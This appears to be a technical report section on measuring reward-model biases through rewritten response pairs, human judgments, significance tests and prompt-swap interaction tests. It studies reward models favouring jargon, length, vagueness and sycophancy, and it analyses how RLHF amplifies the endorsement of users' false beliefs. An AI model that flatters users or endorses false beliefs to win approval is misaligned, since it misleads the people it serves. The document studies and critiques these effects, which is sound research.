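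Some attributes don't apply to some responses. A neutral question about folding clothes has no sentiment to reverse, and rewriting it twice produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues read samples to look for such cases, and used only datasets where the attribute made sense throughout. For an attribute like helpfulness, the rewrite instruction determines what the attribute means. "More helpful" and "more helpful, with additional information" are different changes, so a tester who reports an effect should also report the instruction.

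It often helps to test a narrower attribute than length, such as repetition or detail. A tester can add repetition by restating the previous sentence, or detail by adding an example. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also separates length from verbosity, meaning unnecessary detail or repetition. For verbosity, it rewrites each response twice, once to change the attribute and once as a matched control. It then takes the change each rewrite makes in the reward model's internal representation of the text, and subtracts the control's change from the other. The same method works with scores. For a study of repetition, a suitable control might be a rewrite that rephrases the response without repeating anything.

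Choosing a narrow attribute requires some idea of what to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a model to propose specific mechanisms behind a reward model's choices, then minimally rewrites responses to introduce them. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model's own scores, rather than named attributes, to guide a language model towards responses that the reward model misjudges.

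### Looking for unwanted changes

Simple measurements detect many side effects. *Beyond Agreement* (2024), a study of automatic essay scoring, applied seven measures of length, vocabulary, sentence structure and errors to essays before and after rewriting. For each measure, it reported Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. It also compared embeddings of the two texts to check whether rewriting had preserved the content. For formatting, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) used plain counts, such as characters for length and line breaks for paragraphs.

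In a double-rewrite test, these measurements should compare the two rewrites, because the test's comparison leaves out the original. Comparing the original's score with the second rewrite's is still informative because both have the same value of the attribute, so any average difference shows how large the side effects are that the method has to cancel.

Counts cannot detect that "able" has become "unable", so people have to read some of the pairs. For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators checked language models' edits to scientific papers and judged 88% of the edits to the papers' reasoning correct and 91% plausible. They disagreed more about some other kinds of edit, including 40% of the edits to conclusions. If one pair in eight has a fault that changes the score by 2 points, always in the same direction, the faults alone produce an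 average effect of 0.25 points.

### Telling an effect from chance

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a significance test to check whether a change, such as a typo in the prompt or a translation of the response, makes a reward model less confident in the response that people prefer. For each item, the test uses the difference between the predicted probability $\sigma(\text{margin})$ before and after the change. The same test works for score differences within controlled pairs.

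Suppose six pairs give differences of 0.8, 0.5, 1.1, 0.3, 0.9 and −0.2 in favour of lists. If formatting made no difference, each value would have been as likely to come out with the opposite sign. There are $2^6 = 64$ ways to assign the signs, and only two of them give a total of at least 3.4, the observed one. The probability of such a high total by chance is therefore 2/64, or 3.1%. With hundreds of pairs there are too many combinations to list, so Zang and colleagues draw $B$ of them at random, count the number $c$ that give a result at least as high as the real one, and report

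$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}$$

The differences do not have to follow a normal distribution, and in their data they often did not.

Zang and colleagues test only for a loss of confidence, which suits their purpose. But a tester who wants to know whether lists raise or lower scores has to count extreme totals in both directions, which doubles the probability in the example to 6.3%. Their one-sided test missed that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B became 0.38 standard deviations more confident with longer responses, a larger shift than many of the losses it flagged.

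With enough pairs, almost any average difference becomes statistically significant. In a test with 10,000 pairs, an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations is two standard errors from zero. Zang and colleagues therefore also compute an effect size, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and reject a reward model only if the effect size exceeds a tolerance the tester sets.

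They applied ten kinds of change to 26 reward models, giving 260 tests per type of task. If no change had any effect, about 13 tests would still have $p$-values below the usual 5% threshold. To limit such false alarms, they use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. In the basic procedure, the tester sorts the $p$-values of the $L$ tests from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05\,k/L$, where $k$ is its position in the order, and flags it and all those before it.

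On chat questions, translation significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models, synonyms reduced that of 20, and longer responses reduced that of only 4. Zang and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models rely on surface wording, but two of their published examples also change the content. The synonym example corrects a mistake by changing a Danish "roast beef dish" made from pork belly to a dish of roasted pork belly. In the example of a longer response, the answer to a question about dates changes from Tuesday, the correct answer, to Wednesday. A reward model should change its score in both cases. It is unclear how common such faults are, and no significance test can detect them.

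The loss of confidence seems to matter in training. Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low risk by their measure and five with high risk, and used each to train one language model on clean data and another on altered data. The higher the risk, the worse the model trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in the reward model's accuracy had a correlation of only −0.26 with the same result. Using ten reward models from the two extremes will exaggerate a correlation, but the comparison supports testing margins instead of counting how often the preferred response changes.

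To test for a conditional preference, the tester must compare effects between contexts. A significant effect in instructions and none in letters doesn't show that the effects differ, since there may be fewer letters. To test the difference directly, the tester can shuffle the context labels among the pairs many times and count how often the gap between the two average effects is at least as large as it was with the original labels.

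### A checklist for accepting a set of pairs

The thresholds below are rules of thumb. Each check should hold within every context the test compares, because side effects that occur in only one context, such as letters, can look like a conditional preference.

- One sentence defines the attribute, and the tester has removed responses to which it does not apply.
- Readers who see the two versions without labels can tell which has the attribute in at least 95 of 100 pairs.
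- The same readers find no change in facts, advice or final answer. If they find none in 100 randomly chosen pairs, the true rate is probably below 3%.
- Length, paragraph count, vocabulary and errors differ by less than 0.1 standard deviations between the versions, except where the attribute itself requires a difference.
- The first and third rewrites of a sample receive about the same average score.
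- Adding the attribute to responses that lacked it and removing it from responses that had it give similar effects.
- An irrelevant attribute, such as starting with a vowel, shows no effect, even after the tester adds typos to the responses that have it.
- Before scoring anything, the tester has fixed the smallest effect that matters and the number of tests, and has enough pairs. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 200 pairs, and an effect of 0.1 takes about 800. Testing many attributes at once requires more.

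## Comparing a reward model's attribute effects with people's

Controlled pairs show how much a reward model favours an attribute. To tell whether it favours the attribute too much, and so is biased, we need to know what people choose when they see the same pairs. If 77% of people prefer the router instructions as a list, the correct margin for the list is +1.2, not zero.

### Whom to ask, and how many

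The judges should resemble the people whose preferences the reward model is meant to predict, and they need to know enough to notice the attribute. Almost anyone can judge whether bullet points suit a condolence letter, but few people can tell a vague summary of a research field from a precise one.

Controlled pairs are harder to judge than ordinary ones. *Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024) found that people's preferences become inconsistent when two responses are very similar, and controlled pairs are similar by design. A few votes on a pair are therefore weak evidence of which response most people prefer. If 60% of people prefer one response, a majority of three judges will favour it only 65% of the time, and a majority of 21 judges about 83%.

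The best way to divide a fixed number of judgments among pairs depends on the question. To estimate an average preference within one context, it is better to collect one judgment on each of many pairs. Suppose the share of people who choose the list averages 50% across pairs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Then one judgment on each of 300 pairs estimates the average with a standard error of 2.9 points, while three judgments on each of 100 pairs give a standard error of 3.5 points. To check a reward model pair by pair, the tester needs twenty or more judgments on each pair, so the same total covers fewer pairs.

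### Side by side or one at a time

People may prefer one of two options when they see both together and the other when they see each alone. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for one or both of two used music dictionaries. The first had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the second had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, while students who saw only one offered more for the one that looked new. The difference among students who saw only one was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), but the change between the two formats was (p < 0.001).

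Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When students see the dictionaries side by side, they can compare the number of entries, so they give it more weight.

Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describe an experiment that eliminated the reversal. Students priced two CD players, one with less distortion and one that held more discs. Some also learned the range of distortion among players on the market, which made a player's distortion figure easier to judge without a second player for comparison.

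| | Less distortion, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range unknown, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, seen alone | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, the preferred player depended on the format. With it, students preferred the player with less distortion either way.

The same thing could easily happen with AI responses. Bullets in a condolence letter look wrong even to someone who sees only that letter. Length is harder to judge alone, because few readers know how long a good answer to their question should be. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware put a higher value on 24 intact pieces than on 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones. The preference reversed among people who saw both sets. Similarly, a long answer with a few weak sentences might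 get a lower rating than a shorter answer without them when people rate each one alone.

In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), annotators rated single AI responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, chose the better of two responses or called them equal. In 500 comparisons, the two formats gave the same result 40.6% of the time. In 45.0%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% they produced opposite winners.

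Part of this conflict is ordinary disagreement between annotators, since changing the format caused about as much conflict as changing the annotator. When annotators compared pairs, one annotator matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half a match. The ratings and the choices matched 63.1% of the time under the same scoring.

But the evaluation format did affect which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues used best-of-64 sampling with two reward models, one trained on choices and one on ratings, and measured how often the resulting outputs beat a reference model's. When people compared outputs side by side, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated outputs one at a time, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively.

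The format also affects language models that act as judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) told such judges to consider only whether a response followed its instructions. Assertive, long-winded or flattering text swayed them much more when they compared two responses than when they scored each one alone. Testers comparing a language-model judge with people should therefore use the same format for both.

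Reward models learn from side-by-side choices, so side-by-side judgments are the fair test of whether they learned what annotators preferred. Chatbot users usually see a single response, so separate ratings are closer to their experience. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either format is reliable. Side-by-side judgments are open to particular doubt for controlled pairs, because showing two texts that differ in one respect draws attention to that difference. A reader may then choose based on something they would not otherwise have noticed.

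A reasonable compromise is to collect side-by-side choices on every pair and separate ratings, from different people, on a subset. Separate ratings cost more because detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations 80% of the time takes about 400 ratings of each version.

### A test of five attributes

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison so far. It tested five attributes, with 100 prompts for each: length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. The prompts for length, structure and jargon were single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness prompts were questions about research on language processing, 78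 of them written by people.

GPT-4o wrote the responses and rewrote each one twice, following the *RATE* method. Three people judged each pair and could declare a tie. For four of the attributes, the judges were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain, recruited online, who had passed a screening test for AI tasks. They gave a short reason for each choice. Each of these four studies had 300 participants, and no participant could judge more than three pairs, so no single person's taste could dominate. For vagueness, three of the paper's authors did the judging because the questions required expertise. They presumably knew which version was the vague one and what result the researchers expected.

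The four reward models were all trained on Skywork's public preference dataset and ranged in size from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also judged the pairs.

Let $m_i$ be the reward margin in favour of the attribute on pair $i$. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most of the human judges preferred the version with the attribute and 0 if they preferred the other. Bharadwaj and colleagues define

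$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[m_i>0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\,\mathbb{1}[m_i>0]-h_i\,\big|$$

Skew is the share of pairs on which the reward model favours the attribute. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority pick different responses. Despite its name, it does not involve predicted probabilities.

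Neither measure uses the size of the margin, so a perfect reward model can look bad. Suppose 60% of people prefer the list in every pair, and a reward model has learned exactly this preference, giving the list a margin of 0.41 each time. It scores the list higher in every pair, so its skew is 100%. The majority of three judges favours the list in only 65% of pairs, so its miscalibration is 35%.

### Where the reward models and people disagreed

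Averaged over the five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

| Attribute | Reward models favour it | Human majority favours it | Disagreement | Unanimous human votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | about 90% | about 90% | 12.6% | 42% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less than people | about 50% | 40.6% | 22% |
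| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% | 57% |

The limit for length is derived from the average and the other four figures. The last column is derived from the agreement rates in the paper, which count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The column excludes pairs with no majority for either response, leaving 85 to 98 of the 100 pairs in each set.

The reward models' clearest errors were on jargon and vagueness. They chose the response with more jargon in nearly half of pairs, while people chose it in about one in five. The language-model judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

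For length and sycophancy, the human votes are a weak standard. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, and the real judges were unanimous less often, perhaps because some voted for a tie. The overall human preference for shorter responses is probably real, since 30 of 89 is well below half. But the majority vote on any particular pair is close to arbitrary, so a disagreement rate of around 40% may have little to do with the reward models.

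The vagueness result has a different weakness. In the paper's published example, the precise response is in prose, while the vague one is a list of points with headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". A reward model that gives higher scores to structured responses would favour the vague one even if vagueness itself had no effect on the score. If many of the pairs are like this, a preference for lists explains part of the apparent preference for vagueness.

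### Why the liking for lists is mostly not an error

The reward models favoured the structured response in about nine pairs out of ten, the strongest preference in the study. People favoured it just as often, and disagreed with the models on only 12.6% of pairs (which the paper also gives as about 15%). By this measure the effect is mostly correct, but without human judgments for comparison it would have looked like the worst of the five biases.

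A rule that always picks the structured response would have disagreed with people on about 10.5% of the pairs, slightly fewer than the reward models did. The reward models' agreement with people on structure therefore doesn't show that they can distinguish when a list is suitable. For jargon, a rule that always picks the plainer version would have disagreed on 20.9%, less than half the reward models' rate. The reward models clearly beat the best fixed rule only for sycophancy, where they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs, against roughly 50% for the rule, but the human votes on those pairs were barely consistent.

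Any comparison of this kind should report how often a fixed rule, such as always favouring the attribute or always disfavouring it, disagrees with the human majority. If the majority favours the attribute in a share $h$ of cases, the better of these two rules disagrees with it in a share equal to the smaller of $h$ and $1-h$. A reward model's agreement with people can count as evidence of a conditional preference only if the model disagrees with them less often than that.

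The prompts left little room for a reversal to appear. The questions about structure came from a general chat site, and the researchers kept only grammatical single-sentence questions, which excluded requests for condolence letters. Averaging over a hundred such prompts also hides any reversal among them. To find one, a tester would sort the prompts by context before collecting judgments. With one judgment per pair, it takes about 100 pairs in each of two contexts to detect a 20-point difference in people's choices four times out of five. Detecting a 10-point difference that often takes about 400 pairs in each context.

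The pairs themselves are also open to doubt, because the paper's appendix gives the same GPT-4o instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, but it means readers cannot check what the unstructured versions were supposed to look like.

### Tracing the effects to the training data

To see where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was the preferred response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

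The 65.5% choice rate depends on the size of the preference for structure, while the 90% is the share of controlled pairs on which the reward models favoured structure by any margin. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that training exaggerated the preference. A choice rate of 65.5% corresponds to a margin of 0.64. A reward model with that margin for structure in every context would favour the structured response in every controlled pair, since nothing else differs between the two versions.

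The paper's correlations have the same problem. On the controlled pairs, the researchers correlated the difference in each attribute with the choice between the responses. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models, which on balance favoured these attributes, and −0.12 for people, who on balance disfavoured them. Reward models give the same answer every time and people don't, so we should expect the correlations to differ in size even if both have the same preferences. But noise in people's choices cannot explain the opposite signs.

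Jargon is an example of how that can happen. The preferred response in the training data had slightly more jargon, but when jargon was almost the only difference, people usually chose the plainer text. In ordinary data, jargon probably accompanies expert answers to technical questions, and annotators reward the expertise. A reward model can reduce its loss by giving jargon itself a higher score. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the people, prompts and responses all differed between the two datasets.

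### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

If the training data caused the reward models' errors, extra data might correct them. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither response had a given attribute and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to include it. They then paired the rewritten response with the original preferred response, which they labeled as better. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per attribute, added some ordinary chat data for the structure and jargon attributes, and trained each reward model further.

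Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement came almost entirely from two attributes:

| Attribute | Change in skew (points) | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
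| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

The intervals are calculated as if the results before and after retraining came from separate samples. Both sets of results come from the same pairs, so the intervals may be wider than necessary.

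This pattern makes sense because the response with the attribute loses in every new pair, whatever the prompt. Training on these pairs teaches a general penalty, which helps where people usually dislike the attribute, as with jargon, and does harm where they usually like it, as with lists. When the researchers labelled the training data for structure, they also recorded whether each prompt asked for a list. They could have used that label to make the list the preferred response when the prompt asked for one. That would have been a small step towards teaching a conditional preference, but the procedure they describe doesn't include it.

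Retraining a reward model to correct its bias on one attribute can also shift the bias to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none reported the evidence needed to rule this out. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained on length, jargon and vagueness together, which brought the reward models' preferences on all three closer to people's, but they did not use the retrained models to train a language model.

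### How a small tilt towards agreement grows

Agreement with people is a poor standard for a reward model when people's choices are mistaken. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses prompts in which the user holds a false belief, which some responses endorse and others correct. If annotators tend to prefer endorsement, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will prefer it too, and training a language model on its scores can turn a slight preference into a strong one.

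To get from choices to scores, we first compute the log-odds that annotators choose the endorsing response in each pair with one endorsing and one correcting response, then average over these pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, endorsing responses get a higher average score exactly when this average is positive. The average can be negative even if most annotators prefer the endorsing response in most pairs. For example, if 55% of annotators choose it in nine pairs out of ten and only 2% choose it in the tenth, the log-odds are +0.20 and −3.89. These average to −0.21 over the ten pairs, so correcting responses score higher on average.

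The second step is from scores to behaviour. With the objective described at the start of this report, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. In the simplest case, every endorsing response scores $\Delta$ more than every correcting one. If the starting model endorses the false belief with probability $p$, the trained model does so with probability $p'$, where

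$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose 55% of annotators prefer endorsement, so $\Delta = 0.20$, and the starting model endorses the belief 30% of the time. The trained model endorses it 76% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$. If the starting model never endorsed the belief, the trained model wouldn't either.

Real scores vary within each group. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that endorsement becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among endorsing responses than among correcting ones. When $\beta$ is small, a few endorsing responses with very high scores can make endorsement more common even if corrections score higher on average. Best-of-N sampling behaves similarly because a larger $N$ gives more weight to the highest scores.

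To test the second step, they added a false belief to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, and public reward models scored them. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ sampling increased endorsement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the average scores predicted.

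The first step has less direct support. The experiment did not collect annotators' choices on these prompts, so it cannot show that the gaps came from people. The paper cites earlier evidence that annotators favour responses that match the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness. It also conjectures, but does not test, that this preference is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, since that person may hold the mistaken belief.

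These results are compatible with the finding that reward models favoured sycophancy slightly less than people did. That finding was an average over opinions, and an average near balance can include many prompts on which the reward model gives higher scores to responses that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues also measured scores against the truth, which is the right standard for factual questions, but people's preferences may be the only standard for a question about modern art.

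### Newer reward models

The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested are now old. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists results on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs compare a correct but plain response with a wrong one in a more elaborate style. Two of the four older models scored 49.3% and 42.1%, when guessing would give 50%. A newer Skywork model with eight billion parameters scores 86.5%, and a version trained on far more preference data scores 93.5%. The smallest model in the newer series scores only 54.8%.

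Reward models can do much better on that test and still show attribute effects. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, three of them from the newer Skywork series. On school maths problems, an older model was more likely to prefer the correct answer to a wrong one when the correct answer was long-winded. Several newer models did the opposite, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. People may want a mild penalty for length, since they chose the shorter response in about two thirds of the pairs in the earlier study, but a penalty large enough to outweigh correctness is a mistake.

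The same paper tested each reward model on questions it could otherwise answer, with a user's wrong suggestion added. The models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time (24% to 43% for the newer Skywork models). Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that an eight-billion-parameter model from this series often wrongly favours redundant spacing and invented content.

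These tests mostly use correctness as the standard, but *BiasReducer* uses human choices. Its test set contains 1,000 pairs from Arena in which people preferred the shorter response. The longer response in each pair was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. This set is good for catching reward models that are swayed by length and formatting, but it cannot show whether their average preference for these attributes matches people's. It leaves out every pair in which people chose the longer response, so a reward model that always picked the shorter one would get a perfect score. No published study seems to have repeated the full comparison, with people and newer reward models judging the same controlled pairs.

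## Changing the prompt while the responses stay fixed

A reward model can do well in training without using the prompt, because nearly every pair of responses in a dataset appears with only one prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that the loss falls whenever the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores grows, whether or not that gap depends on the prompt. If no response appears twice in the dataset, a table with one score per response could fit every recorded choice without using the prompts.

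Such a table would be useless on new responses, but a network that ignores prompts can do fairly well on them, because the prompt can often be guessed from the response. A text that opens with "Dear Sam, I was so sorry to hear about your mother" is almost certainly a letter of condolence. A network that scores the response alone can therefore favour prose in letters and lists in router manuals. It fails when two prompts call for opposite rankings of the same two texts, as they might if one prompt asks for a quick reference and the other for something to read aloud.

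### Swapping in unrelated prompts

One simple test is to keep both responses and replace the prompt. Mao and colleagues did this with QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, on two of its own training datasets. For each pair, they computed the reward margin under the original prompt and under other prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The new margins varied with the prompt but stayed centred near the original ones. Mao and colleagues conclude that the margin depends mainly on the responses.

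Still, reward models' scores do depend on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored about 1,000 responses with six other reward models, pairing each response with its own prompt and with four random ones. With a wrong prompt, the average score fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. The response's own prompt gave the highest of the five scores 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

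The two results are compatible. If a wrong prompt lowers both responses' scores by three points, the margin between them stays the same. Reward models evidently detect when a response is off topic, but this alone doesn't make their preference between two responses conditional on the prompt.

### A prompt-free and a prompt-related part

Mao and colleagues split the margin between two responses into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part, which is whatever remains. Write $m(x)$ for the margin under prompt $x$ and $d$ for the prompt-free part. They choose $d$ so that

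$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(m(x)-d\big)\big]=\tfrac12$$

where the average runs over the prompts that might go with these two responses. After subtracting $d$, the reward model has no overall leaning towards either response until it receives a prompt. The paper derives this condition from information theory, by requiring that the prompt-related choice share no information with the choice averaged over prompts.

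They average probabilities because one extreme score can dominate an average of scores. In their example, one response scores 1,000,000 under one prompt in 1,000 and 0 under the rest, while the other scores 0 under that prompt and 1 under the rest. The first response has a much higher average score, but the second scores higher under 999 of every 1,000 prompts.

The left side of the equation falls steadily as $d$ rises, so a binary search finds the solution without any extra model. Take people's margins for lists, +2 in instructions and −1 in letters, with the two contexts equally likely, and search between −4 and 4:

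| Guess for $d$ | Average probability | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.575 | too high, so raise $d$ |
| 2 | 0.274 | too low, so lower $d$ |
| 1 | 0.425 | too low, so lower $d$ |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | stop |

For people, the prompt-free part is 0.5, and the prompt-related part is +1.5 in instructions and −1.5 in letters. A reward model that gives lists a margin of 0.5 everywhere also has a prompt-free part of 0.5, but its prompt-related part is zero. The prompt-free part therefore doesn't indicate an error, because here it is the same for people and for a model that ignores context. It also depends on the mix of prompts, as the average attribute effect does.

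In practice, the right mix of prompts is hard to know. When the probability of a response given a prompt isn't available, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight $p$ and divide the remaining $1-p$ equally among randomly drawn prompts. If $p$ is 1, the whole margin counts as prompt-free, so the split between the prompt-free and prompt-dependent parts depends partly on the researcher's choice of $p$.

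### Choosing which pairs to train on

Mao and colleagues use the split to decide which pairs to train on first. At each step they compute the prompt-free margin in favour of the chosen response and train only on pairs whose margin is below a threshold. The other pairs go back into the pool for possible use later. They set the threshold by sorting recent margins into two clusters and keeping a running average of the boundary between them.

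Suppose a reward model has started to favour lists whatever the prompt. If people chose a list for the router, the prompt-free margin is already large, so training leaves that pair for later. Training immediately uses a pair where people chose prose for the letter, because its prompt-free margin is negative. The method thus gives more weight to the rare comparisons that barely affect the overall loss.

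Mao and colleagues first tried this on two altered versions of SHP, a public preference dataset, with a one-billion-parameter model. In one version, the longer response was chosen in 80% of pairs. Ordering the data raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%.

The other version comes close to teaching a conditional preference. For half of the pairs in SHP, the researchers added a copy with the opposite label and an extra sentence in the prompt. The sentence was a request for the shortest possible response if people had chosen the longer one, and for the longest possible response otherwise. A score that ignores the prompt can rank only one of the two copies correctly. After ordinary training, the prompt-free part still dominated the margins, and it tended to favour the responses that people had originally rejected. RewardBench accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for training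 without the altered copies. Ordering the data raised accuracy to 51.6%. Mao and colleagues explain that their method gave priority to the original pairs. RewardBench doesn't test whether the model learned to obey the added sentence, so the recovery may come more from avoiding the altered copies than from learning from them.

On ordinary data the gains were larger. The comparison method, RRM, adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data.

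| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Ordered data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench, from Llama 3 8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| RewardBench, from Mistral 7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, best of 32 | 35.8% | 41.1% | 44.7% |
| MT-Bench score, second turn | 6.51 | 7.46 | 8.03 |

The first two rows give results for the reward models. The other two give results for language models that used a reward model trained on SHP, either to pick from 32 responses (third row) or to select training data (fourth row). The win rate is adjusted for length. These are good results for a method that needs no new labels, but none of the tests changes the prompt while keeping the responses fixed. The results show that the reward models became more accurate, which could happen without any improvement in conditional preferences.

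### When a margin should survive

If the swapped-in prompt asks for the capital of Peru, neither the numbered router instructions nor the paragraph answers it. Someone who has to choose may still prefer the list because it is easier to read or, if one version contains a mistake, prefer the other because it is accurate. The margin that remains after the swap could therefore match the margin people would give. Mao and colleagues did not ask people to judge the swapped pairs, so their test cannot show how much of the remaining margin is an error.

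Some margins, such as the one for accuracy, should persist under almost any change of prompt, because people want accuracy whatever their purpose. Mao and colleagues want the prompt-free part of the margin to be small in absolute terms, because they regard a large one as prejudice. This standard is reasonable for length or formatting but too strict for accuracy.

Random prompts also differ from those in actual use, where the language model writes each response for the given prompt and responses are rarely off topic. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried prompts for related tasks, and scores still fell by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. Related prompts are a better choice, but a fall in scores doesn't show that the margin between responses changed.

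### Crossing an attribute with two contexts

A stronger test uses two prompts that both responses could plausibly answer. The router and condolence prompts are unsuitable because no text answers both. Instead, both prompts could supply the same notes on the arrangements for a memorial service, such as the start time, parking and speakers. One prompt asks for a write-up for the volunteers preparing the hall, and the other asks for one for the dead man's mother. The two responses contain the same sentences, formatted as a list in one and as prose in the other. Most people would presumably prefer the list for the volunteers and the prose for the mother.

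Call the prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the responses $y_L$ (list) and $y_P$ (prose). The interaction is

$$I=\big[r(x_1,y_L)-r(x_1,y_P)\big]-\big[r(x_2,y_L)-r(x_2,y_P)\big]$$

Each bracket is an ordinary margin, so the part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels within it. Any part that depends only on the response cancels between the brackets, because the same two responses appear in both. A score of the form $f(x)+g(y)$ therefore has an interaction of exactly zero, even if the model has learned to recognise letters from their wording.

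The tester then asks people to choose between the same responses under each prompt, and compares their interaction with the reward model's. This answers the objection to random swaps, because people's choices determine how much of the margin should survive. If people's margins are the familiar +2 and −1, their interaction is $2-(-1)=3$:

| | Practical prompt | Personal prompt | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
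| People | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| Context-blind model | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Model that favours lists too much | +4 | +1 | 3 |
| Model that adapts too little | +1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The third row shows why a tester should report both margins as well as the interaction. That model's margin changes by the right amount between prompts, but the model still scores the list higher for the mother's prompt. The fourth model gets both signs right, and its only fault may be that all its scores are on a smaller scale. The tester can check this by rescaling the model's margins, before comparing them again, so that its predicted choice rates fit people's choices on ordinary pairs.

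The reward model's side of the test is cheap, at four scores for each pair of responses. People's side costs more. With $n$ judgments under each prompt, and choice rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the list, the standard error of their interaction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n\,p_1(1-p_1)}+\frac{1}{n\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

In the example, $p_1$ is 0.88 and $p_2$ is 0.27, so the standard error is about $3.8/\sqrt{n}$. About 15 judgments per prompt are enough to distinguish people's interaction of 3 from zero at least four times out of five. Distinguishing it from a reward model's interaction takes about 115 judgments per prompt if the model's interaction is 2, and about 460 if it is 2.5.

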